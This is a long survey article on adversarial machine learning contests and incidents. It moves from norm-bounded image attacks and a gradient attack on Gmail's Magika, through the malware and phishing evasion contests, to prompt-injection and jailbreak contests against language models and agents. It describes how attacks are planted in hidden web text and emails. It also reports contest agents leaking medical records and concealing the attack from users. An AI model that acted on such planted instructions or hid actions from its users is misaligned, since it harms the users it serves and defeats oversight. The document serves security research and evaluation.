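| Harmless-looking text added to malware fools the Cylance virus scanner | Outsiders who reported it | A robust model |
| Queries to a translation service yield a copy of its model | Academics | None needed |
| A face-recognition company exposes its data and code | Outsiders who reported it | Better data storage and fewer details in answers, plus a robust model |
| A printed sticker on a hat defeats face recognition | Academics | Cropping, or a person who looks at the picture |
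| A copied model helps emails pass the Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders who reported it | None needed, since other layers still worked |
| Deepfakes of stolen photos fool a Chinese tax office, at a cost of $77 million | Criminals | Registration in person and cryptographic keys |
| Bing copies Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft denies it | None needed |
| A sound played during speech fools voice identification | Academics | Calls from registered phones only |

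Only the tax fraud and the alleged copying involved someone who stood to gain, and neither depended on a change too small to notice. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that people carried out without an algorithm, so their selection should have favored technical attacks.

They also calculate when a robust model is worthwhile, using a formula much like Goodfellow's for the break-even rate. They assume, in the robust model's favor, that it handles attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Even so, the 2024 record holder for CIFAR-10 would be worthwhile only if attackers supplied at least about 6% of the inputs, close to the 7% from Goodfellow's formula.

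Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They found few alternatives in the Cylance case, because anyone could buy the scanner and reverse-engineer it. They also consider research on attacks and defenses valuable as basic science.

Other collections show similar patterns, although companies have little reason to publish their failures. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* collects 32 AI security incidents, many of which happened because someone neglected ordinary security and privacy practices. The exploits recorded in *Mind the Gap* (2024) include malicious software packages and malware that got past detectors.

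The newest records are mostly about language models, and the attacks in them use plain text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists an incident in which an instruction hidden in a proposed code change made GitLab's coding assistant send private source code to the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an AI system will read while it works for someone else. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Attackers have therefore started to target AI systems directly, but their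 methods have little in common with those used in the contests.

### Where a change has to be small

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who had to make changes that nobody could notice. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which the size of a change matters. Either people decide the correct label, or people see the same input as the machine and would notice heavy noise. Several newer settings meet at least one of these conditions.

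Hidden instructions on web pages often have to escape human notice. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes white text on a white background, which website owners once used to manipulate search engines. The same trick turned up in a US court filing in 2026. A program that reads the underlying text finds the instruction, while a person sees a blank space. The visible page is unchanged, so the Lp size of the change is zero. A model that resists every change inside the norm ball would still be vulnerable, because the attack doesn't change the pixels.

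An agent that reads screenshots fits the norm-bounded threat model more closely, since an attacker could try to hide an instruction in the pixels of a picture. If a person is watching the same screen, the attacker has a reason to keep the pattern faint. But an attacker who places an advertisement on a page can usually choose the picture, so there is no original it must resemble, and even an obvious pattern may pass as decoration. A norm bound would cover some of these attacks but miss many others.

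The norm-bounded threat model best fits people who alter their own pictures to protect them. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds imperceptible changes to a photo before the owner shares it. If someone then tries to edit the photo with an image generator, the result looks unrealistic. Artists who want to keep image generators from imitating their work are in a similar position. Both groups want to publish a particular picture without visible damage, and they control every pixel. An Lp norm captures this fairly well, though owners might also accept a slight shift or crop that the norm would rule out.

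This answers the challenge from 2018 but gives little support to contests that reward robust models. The person who makes the small change is the one who needs protection, and a model that resisted the change would help whoever wants to misuse the picture. Owners also have to choose their protection before they post a picture, and developers can then train later models to ignore that protection.

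Film pirates who promise better quality have to stay closer to the original, but they can still add borders or crop the picture. A phishing page must also resemble the page it imitates. Victims compare it with their memory of that page, so a logo can differ visibly and still deceive them. In both cases, the attacker has to preserve a resemblance that a norm ball captures poorly.

### A gradient attack on Gmail

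Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, provide the strongest evidence that gradient attacks matter outside the laboratory. Running every malware scanner on every attachment is impractical for Gmail, so it first looks for known malware, then uses several tools to identify the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One of these tools is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of each file. An attacker who fools Magika may get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner, which is much easier than fooling the right one.

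Google had published Magika, and Gmail used exactly the same weights, so any attacker had white-box access. The team adapted a gradient-guided attack on language models and tested it in three stages:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Magika alone, with no need to keep the file working | 5 changed bytes fooled it in 90% of cases |
| Magika alone, with seven common file types that had to keep working | 13 changed bytes fooled it in 90% of cases; with more changes, the attack always worked |
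| The whole Gmail system | A malicious PDF reached a second account that the team controlled |

The 90% figure applies only to Magika. The team tested Gmail as a whole with one file, which they chose because popular virus scanners did not recognize it. Gmail's other checks also limited the attack, and the file would not have opened normally on every computer. The team had Google's permission and targeted no real users, so the study shows that a gradient attack can work on a deployed system but not that criminals have used one.

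The critics are still right about the constraint, since malware authors have no reason to prefer changing 13 bytes to changing 1,000. Nasr and colleagues say so too, and count bytes only to show how vulnerable the network is and to compare defenses. The critics' complaint about the attacker's knowledge fails here, because the attacker had the weights. The system's other layers made the attack harder, but one weak model was enough to let a malicious file through.

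The team then tried adversarial training as a defense. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time. For a service that handles so many files, even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of people, and the team dropped the method.

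Google instead deployed a version of Magika that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes fooled this version only about 20% of the time. The defense does not stop an attacker who has the key or can send the system enough queries, and enough random changes can also fool the network. It would add little to Magika's score on RobustBench, where attackers know everything about the model. Google only aimed to make Magika strong enough that attackers would find it easier to attack another part of the system.

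## Image, malware and phishing contests without a norm bound

Malware has to keep working and a phishing page has to stay convincing, so a contest can require that instead of limiting the norm of the attacker's changes. Between 2018 and 2022, several organizers tried to run contests without a norm bound. They used human judges, a web browser or a sandbox (an isolated computer that runs suspicious programs and records what they do) to decide whether an attack was valid.

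### Birds, bicycles and confident mistakes

In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, Google Brain announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. Its six organizers included Goodfellow and Carlini. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) agreed with the critics that real attackers are often not limited to small changes.

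Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very simple task: does a picture show a bird or a bicycle? People can answer this reliably for almost any picture, and ordinary networks can answer it perfectly on ordinary test photographs, but a hand-written program probably could not. A classifier could also abstain. Attackers would have its code and weights and could submit any picture they liked, including new photographs, 3D renderings and composites. One confident mistake would break a defense, so the test set attack, which norm-bounded contests ignore, would count. The contest was to run as follows:

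1. A new defense has to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures without a mistake, and may abstain on the rest. It also has to withstand every attack picture from earlier rounds.
2. Every few weeks, a review board "stakes" the most promising defenses by offering a small prize to whoever breaks them. Teams can also pay to stake their own.
3. Each attacking team may submit up to ten pictures a day. At the end of the week, the organizers publish the pictures and send them to at least three human judges.
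4. A picture counts only if every judge is certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must be real, complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the picture.
5. Defenders who find a picture ambiguous can appeal to the review board.
6. The first staked defense to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize pool. The other half goes to attackers.

The 80% rule applied only to clean pictures, so a defense could abstain on every attack and still win. Brown and colleagues accepted this because they wanted models that can detect when their predictions are uncertain. A home assistant can ask the user when it is unclear who should receive a message, but abstaining is less useful for a car in traffic.

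### The warm-up

The contest was meant to drop the norm bound, but before opening it, the organizers wanted to see a defense beat three fixed attacks, two of which were norm-bounded. The first generated 1,000 pictures inside an L∞ ball with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from a model's outputs. The second, the boundary attack, generated 100 pictures with small L2 changes. The third rotated and shifted 1,000 pictures.

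Brown and colleagues expected that tricks could beat fixed attacks, and published one such trick. Their "defense" added random noise to each picture and reported only 0 or 1 for each class. The noise kept moving the boundary that the boundary attack tried to follow, and the 0 or 1 outputs gave SPSA no gradient to estimate. The trick completely stopped both norm-bounded attacks without making the classifier any better.

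The table shows accuracy on the 80% of pictures that each model kept after abstaining on the rest.

| Entry | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA (L∞) | Boundary attack (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain's undefended network | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

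Qin and Uesato won with a form of adversarial training, the standard defense against norm-bounded attacks. Their win is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks, because the undefended network already withstood most of the rotations and shifts.

The organizers then wrote on the project page that they were verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest. That notice is still up, and the page lists results for the warm-up but no staked defenses or prizes. The code is now in the public collection of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization. The full contest apparently never opened, so nobody learned whether any defense could have lasted 90 days. The organizers gave no reason on the page.

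### How distance returned in the 2021 ImageNet contest

Three years later, Alibaba and Tsinghua University helped organize another contest for "unrestricted" attacks. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argued that large, visible changes were the greater threat in practice. Attackers had to alter given ImageNet photographs without changing what these showed, so the attacks were content-preserving despite the contest's name.

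In each of the first two stages, a program scored 5,000 altered pictures:

score = 100 × S × F × P.

S is the share of pictures that fooled the target networks. F and P lie between 0 and 1 and shrink as the altered pictures move away from the originals. F compares the two sets of pictures as a whole. P uses LPIPS, the distance based on a neural network's internal responses. If d is the LPIPS distance, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and values above 0.7 lowered to 0.7, then

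P = √(1 − 2(d − 0.2)).

A distance of up to 0.2 did not lower the score, 0.45 lowered it by 29%, and 0.7 or more reduced it to zero. The contest thus replaced the norm ball with another distance limit. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop entrants from submitting public pictures that networks already misclassified, a practice they considered meaningless. But that practice is close to the test set attack, which Gilmer and colleagues had wanted researchers to take seriously.

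In the final stage, people replaced the formula. Five raters decided by majority vote whether each successful attack had kept the picture's content, and five rated its visual quality. A picture earned up to one point, so the maximum was 5,000. About a hundred teams had made 3,007 submissions over the contest. The top five were:

| Team | Machine score in the second stage | Final score from people | How the team limited its changes |
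|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 74.93 | 2,210 | L∞, using the smallest of seven limits (4 to 64 out of 255) that seemed sufficient |
| GoodAdv | 57.32 | 2,114 | Concentrated them in fine detail, which people notice less |
| DemiguiseWoo | 63.31 | 1,861 | Penalties for LPIPS distance and for squared pixel differences |
| Advers | 66.27 | 1,816 | L∞, 32/255 |
| fangzheng00 | 56.37 | 1,805 | L∞, 16/255 |

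Three of the five teams chose an L∞ limit that the rules did not require. Advers tried many other methods and found that L∞ changes got a higher machine score. AdvRandom, DemiguiseWoo and fangzheng00 also used momentum, the technique used to win the attack tracks in 2017. Habit may explain some of this, but the scoring also gave teams a good reason to keep their images close to the originals.

The raters judged quality differently from the formula. GoodAdv had a lower machine score than Advers in the second stage but finished two places above it. The comparison is rough because the pictures were different and teams could change their methods. Even the winner's successful pictures averaged only 2.85 out of 5 for quality, so its L∞ limit did not prevent noticeable changes.

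### Malware that had to keep working

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) began in 2019 with malicious Windows programs. *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, by the security company and co-sponsor Endgame, explained that academic work had mostly stayed with images because malware is "mathematically inconvenient", as changing one byte can break a program. Entrants had to alter 50 programs to fool detection models without changing how the programs behaved in a sandbox.

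| Year | Tracks | Participation | Best attack results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Attacks on three public malware models | About 70 registered; 11 fooled at least one model | 150 of 150 points |
| 2020 | Malware attacks and defenses | About 60 registered; 5 fooled at least one model; 2 valid outside defenses | 150 of 150 points |
| 2021 | Malware attacks and defenses; phishing attacks | Over 120 registered; 6 malware defenses; 9 phishing entrants | Malware: 196 evasions, not a perfect score; phishing: 70 of 70 points, by four entrants |
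| 2022 | Phishing and face-recognition attacks | 78,214 phishing requests and 891,640 face-recognition requests | Winners: Biagio Montaruli (phishing) and Alex Meinke (faces) |

The 2019 entrants had the models' weights and could have used gradients, but MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* lists simpler ways to evade detection: adding extra data, copying in parts of harmless programs, and compressing or encrypting the program. The targets were also weak. Endgame had set the three models to detect all 50 programs, which made two of them also flag more than half of harmless files. Endgame conceded that real attackers change a program's source code more often than the finished file, so this contest was somewhat artificial too.

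In 2020, entrants could submit defenses, which had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and answer within five seconds. A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won this track. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the team's system, which combined several kinds of model with a "stateful" defense that takes earlier submissions into account. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had banned classifiers from storing earlier pictures, but a real security product can keep records of earlier inputs.

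A team from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil won the attack track. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) report that repeating one of their 2019 methods earned only 44 points, none of them against the Braunschweig defense. They reached 150 points by hiding each malicious program inside one that resembled an ordinary Windows application and disguising the hidden part. This took 741 queries, or about five per point. One of the three targets was their own defense, so they already knew how it worked.

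Testing that defense on old attacks also failed to reveal its weakness to new ones. Before the contest, it had detected 88.9% of 594 altered programs from the 2019 contest, but it then missed all 50 of the team's new ones. When the team retrained it with the 594 old attacks, it detected all 50 but also flagged 78.5% of harmless Windows programs, up from 0.1%. Ceschin and colleagues attribute this to the disguised malware having the same features as harmless software. Training on attacks is the most successful defense against norm-bounded attacks, but the version they tried here was unusable.

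The attacks carried over to commercial products. *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, by the security company CUJO AI, reports a small test on ten of the programs. On average, 79% of the antivirus engines detected the originals and 62% detected the winning versions, although nobody had designed those versions to fool these products. Repackaging the originals with an ordinary file-compression tool lowered the rate more, to 53%.

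The defenses seemed much stronger in 2021. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*, attackers made almost 90,000 malware submissions and got past the best defenses less than 0.2% of the time, but the top entrants each got 25 to 32 programs past all six defenses. Many failed attempts can make the average success rate look reassuringly low, as weak attacks did in the 2017 competition.

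### Phishing pages and famous faces

In the 2021 phishing track, entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and could rewrite the code freely as long as each page looked the same in Chrome. They had to fool seven models of increasing difficulty. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports that the company's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score, while the winners, from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320. The winners encoded each page, mixed in a passage from the Bible to make the text look more natural, and had the browser rebuild the original. The entrant who made the most queries, 110,222, came last with three points.

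The browser test was strict enough to reject an early attempt by Ryan Reeves, who finished third, because the page looked slightly different in the screenshot. In effect, the rule set a norm limit of about zero on what the user saw and no limit on the code. Real phishers can also change what the user sees. *Raze to the Ground* and the 2021 winners kept pages looking the same, but *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out that a detector can easily catch an exact copy of a real page by comparing the two visually. Attackers may therefore do better with visible changes. Only people can judge whether a visibly changed page is still convincing, and the 2024 study asked them to do so.

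For 2022, CUJO AI trained some models on the page as the browser had rebuilt it, and the encoding trick stopped working. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* also describes a new track in which entrants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model mistook each celebrity for each of the other nine. The organizers measured each altered photograph's similarity to the original, but the ranking counted only the model's confidence in the wrong name, so an attack that visibly turned one face into another could score as well as a subtle one. The organizers agreed that a future contest should make more use of the similarity measure.

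### The cost of judging without a norm

Human judging takes much more work than checking a norm limit. In the 2021 ImageNet contest, the winning entry's scores imply that it fooled the target on about 3,900 of the 5,000 final pictures. Five people judged each of these for content and five for quality, so this entry alone required about 39,000 judgments. The bird-or-bicycle organizers kept the work manageable by allowing teams only ten pictures a day, which would also have limited how thoroughly attackers could search for mistakes.

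The sandbox was cheaper but unreliable. In 2019, the organizers needed three weeks and about sixty code changes to get it more or less working. During that time it accepted broken programs, rejected working ones and led some entrants to believe they had perfect scores. In 2020, a new bug let crashed programs count as valid for the last five days of the contest. The organizers declared Reeves the winner and noticed the error only when they read his solution. After they corrected the results, the Brazilian team had won. The sandbox also limited which malware the organizers could use, because they needed programs that behaved consistently in it.

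Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, describe a way to avoid most of this checking. They agree with the critics that an Lp norm may mean nothing for malware, but they keep the form of the norm-bounded problem:

maximize L(θ, h(x; δ), y) over all δ with g(δ) ≤ ε.

Here h applies changes from a list of edits that should preserve the program's function, and δ sets which changes to make and how strongly. The function g measures their size, for example by counting the bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. If the list is reliable, nobody has to run every altered program in a sandbox. The test is then exact again and needs little computation, but it covers only the changes on the list.

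MLSEC ran for four years without a norm bound, drew in security professionals and produced attacks that also worked on commercial products, so critics were right that such contests are possible. But its models, files and rules changed from year to year, so nobody can tell from the scores whether defenses improved, whereas researchers can compare a norm-bounded result from 2018 with one from 2024.

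The image contests produced little lasting work. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, later tried several simple tasks with unrestricted attackers and gave up after a few months of disappointing progress. Chen and colleagues planned to turn the attacks from their contest into a benchmark.

MLSEC had more lasting effects, although its organizers dropped the malware tracks in 2022. Ceschin and colleagues released their attack code and a website where others could test altered programs against several detectors. Montaruli, the 2022 phishing winner, later led the research in *Raze to the Ground*. Hyrum Anderson, who proposed the first MLSEC, co-wrote Apruzzese and colleagues' study of how phishers get past a commercial filter.

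## Contests on language models

From 2023 on, organizers also ran public contests in which contestants attacked language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Contestants could write almost anything, and many scenarios copied real attacks, such as planting instructions in an email. These contests came closest to testing what critics of the norm ball had asked for.

Contestants used jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, which make it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker types a direct injection into the chat, but plants an indirect one in material the model will read, such as an email.

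Rando and colleagues, in their 2026 position paper, explain why jailbreak research did not adopt the norm ball. Image researchers needed a rule that kept a picture's content the same, because turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt to stay close to. Most contest organizers stopped limiting the input and instead judged an attack by whether it produced a specified output, which could be an exact phrase, a secret or a particular action.

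### A phrase, a secret and an email

The HackAPrompt contest drew over 2,800 people in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, each of which gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Contestants had to make the model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. A program could check either result, and nobody had to produce anything harmful. Contestants solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution.

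The rules did contain a mild limit on size. Others had suggested restricting the length of users' input as a defense, so shorter prompts scored higher. In the organizers' example, a 500-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) that solves a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT, which counted double, earns

2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points.

Cutting the prompt to 50 tokens would add less than 5%, so length mattered mainly between contestants who had already succeeded.

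A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, let teams build the defenses too. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, report that teams submitted 72 defenses, each made of instructions and output filters that protected a random six-character secret. The organizers accepted the 44 that still let the model do ordinary work, since a model that refuses every request keeps its secret but is useless. Attackers could then practice on each defense without limit before a scored round. If n teams broke a defense, each of them earned

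(1,050 − 50 · number of chats + bonus for speed) · 0.85ⁿ.

A team earned over four times as much for breaking a defense that no other team broke as for breaking one that ten teams broke, given the same number of chats and the same bonus. The 2017 image competition averaged over all defenses and gave no extra reward for breaking a hard one.

Attackers broke all 44 defenses, although only 4% of their 137,063 chats produced a secret. Longer conversations helped, with 15% of successful chats containing four or more attacker messages, compared with 6% of the others. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that the task was narrow and that teams had designed many attacks and defenses for six-character strings. An exact target can therefore encourage tricks that work only in the contest, much as the MNIST network learned thresholds that worked only for its ε.

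*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) set a more realistic task. Contestants sent an email to a simulated office assistant. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defenses missed it, and the assistant sent a message with the right content to the right address. Contestants knew how the defenses worked but could not see the assistant's replies.

In the first phase, which ended in February 2025, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 emails passed every stage. Of the roughly 180,000 emails the defenses missed, 4% made the assistant send a message, while 19% of the 183,000 they caught would have done so. Emails that looked harmless enough to escape detection were apparently less likely to make the assistant act.

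The organizers then strengthened the defenses and invited new attacks. In the five-week second phase, nobody got past all the defenses combined on GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the two models to attack. No defense in the SaTML contest had done so well. But every level of this contest had the same goal, sending an email, and only the hardest also required stealing a figure from another message. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that more goals would have spread the contestants too thinly over the 64 combinations of task, model and defense. So even without a norm bound, the organizers had to narrow the problem to get comparable results.

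### Contests against AI agents

An agent can use tools, for example to move money or change files, so a successful attack can do more than produce bad text. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a contest to attack agents, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Over 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. Every model failed at least once on every forbidden behavior. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%.

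Some of these violations were too varied for a program to recognize. AI systems judged the entries first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

Unlike the image contests, Gray Swan's next contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, also required that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer hid it. The organizers chose the passing mark of 7 based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

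This contest addresses only one of the three complaints about realism. The attacker had a realistic aim and no norm bound, but could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. At the organizers' request, the models also ran without the extra filters that companies often add. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message. That is too strong if it means nobody could achieve higher rates, since more skilled contestants might have.

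| Contest | Participants | Attempts | How the organizers judged success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 people | About 600,000 | Exact phrase or key | 7.7% of practice prompts, 83.2% of submitted ones |
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 registered teams | 137,063 | Exact secret | 4.0% |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 people | 461,640 | Exact action, undetected | Under 1% in the first phase |
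| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | About 1.8 million | AI judges, with human appeals | About 3.4% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (report 2026) | 464 people | 271,588 | Program and AI judge | 3.2% |

Gray Swan has repeated the last contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should address the complaint that contests test models without their surrounding systems.

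### What the success rates leave out

The percentages in the table do not show which contests were harder. HackAPrompt has two very different rates because contestants experimented in a practice area and then submitted mostly prompts that already worked. The 2025 challenge has a rate of 3.4% per attempt, but its organizers report an average of 12.7% per session.

Rates within one contest are also hard to compare, because contestants choose where to spend their time. In a later contest with pairs of otherwise identical tasks, attacks on one model succeeded 12.8% of the time without a detector and 32.5% of the time with one. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much, so the difference probably has more to do with who attacked each version and how often.

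Abdelnabi and colleagues reduced this problem by counting teams instead of attempts. Of the teams that attempted the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually solved it against a text classifier alone and 17% against all the defenses together. Successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to first get past a text classifier, but 506 to first get past a language model that checked each email for attacks.

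A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, however. Contestants found successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so an attacker who needs to succeed in one of the other 24 might keep failing.

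None of these figures shows whether language models became safer after 2023, because the models, tasks and judges all changed. The malware contests had the same problem. Replaying one set of attacks against several models gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the results depend heavily on which model the attacks first broke. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testing a strong model only with attacks that broke weaker ones can therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

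### AgentDojo and the fixed attack

AgentDojo is a benchmark designed to combine a realistic attacker with exact scoring. *AgentDojo* (2024) presents 97 tasks for an agent, in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, and 629 tests in which an attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program inspects the simulated world after each run to check, for example, whether money has left the account, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, which helps distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that lack the skill to carry it out.

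This comes close to what both sides of the image dispute wanted. Rando and colleagues agree that such setups measure success and usefulness precisely, but add that new tasks take a lot of work to build and that the environments are simulated. When a human contest used the scoring program, judges also had to correct some of its decisions.

AgentDojo's larger weakness is its fixed set of attacks, which defenders soon learned to beat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these attacks with an automated search that adapted to each defense and could query the system up to 800 times. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The column for ordinary tasks gives the share that the agent completed.

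| Defense | How it works | Ordinary tasks | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |

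PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search still got past them most of the time. Both defenses also made the agent much less useful. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even without a defense, so a test using only that attack would have suggested that the undefended model was safe, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

LLMail-Inject showed the same gap with human-written attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks but 32% of the time against replayed contest emails. GPT-5's failure rate rose from at most 0.2% on older agent benchmarks to 22.8% on the contest emails.

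Exact scoring is therefore compatible with realistic tasks, but it does not make a test strong. To strengthen its test, RobustBench used four attacks and accepted better ones from outsiders. AgentDojo's creators also expected others to add stronger attacks. They suggested limiting the length or format of a planted message, which could better reflect what real attackers can do. Input bounds may thus return to the field, this time based on attackers' actual constraints, as critics wanted. For example, an attacker may only be able to write in a short product review or a calendar entry.

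Newer benchmarks also test for the opposite mistake, ignoring helpful instructions. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn has longer tasks than earlier benchmarks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside material would resist injection perfectly but fail such tasks. It would resemble the over-stable image classifiers that kept their answer when what the picture showed had changed.

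### People against automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The team also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which let them compare human attackers with automated search.

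The human participants and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defense. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. People had more chances to succeed, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Individual results were much closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

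The comparison shows that a large group of people can find weaknesses that one run of a good algorithm misses, but not that the typical person is better than the algorithm. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search considerably. The models and the search date from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

Even a rough tie between people and algorithms would have been surprising in image research, where algorithms such as projected gradient descent need little computation and break defenses far more reliably than any person could. Those algorithms need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, and text cannot change that way. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defenses has more in common with computer security, where experts design an attack for each target, than with research on adversarial images.

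### Too vague to study, or real at last?

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. For jailbreaks, "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still fail wherever the judge is wrong. It is also unclear which attacks should count. For example, a model that repeats a harmful text supplied by the user has produced harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness.

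When a problem has no clear limits, defenders cannot prove anything about it or search systematically for the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may not be able to repeat an experiment. Rando and colleagues still see value in demonstrating real dangers, even vaguely defined ones, but for scientific understanding they want exact sub-problems like the norm ball. They argue that if researchers cannot solve those, there is little hope of solving the vaguer problems.

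They also give the best reply to their own position, which is that the problems may look harder because researchers have moved from a toy problem to real security. Researchers could have invented toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers without limits. On this view, progress is slow because the field finally did what its critics had recommended in 2018.

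The contests support parts of both positions. Success was often easy to define for prompt injection, because a program can check whether an assistant sent a certain email. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, so their complaint about definitions applies mainly to jailbreaks, though their complaint about the difficulty of finding strong attacks applies to both jailbreaks and prompt injection. When nobody broke the combined defenses in the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organizers could not tell whether the defenses were sound or the contestants had run out of time. Image researchers face the same uncertainty in principle, but their standard attacks are strong enough to reduce it greatly.

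*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Schwinn and colleagues, makes more specific proposals. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which a simple program can detect, instead of asking a judge about harm in general. They could also train a model to hide a key unless it receives a particular input, so they know in advance that a successful attack exists. The paper recommends open models with fixed versions and leaderboards that anyone can check.

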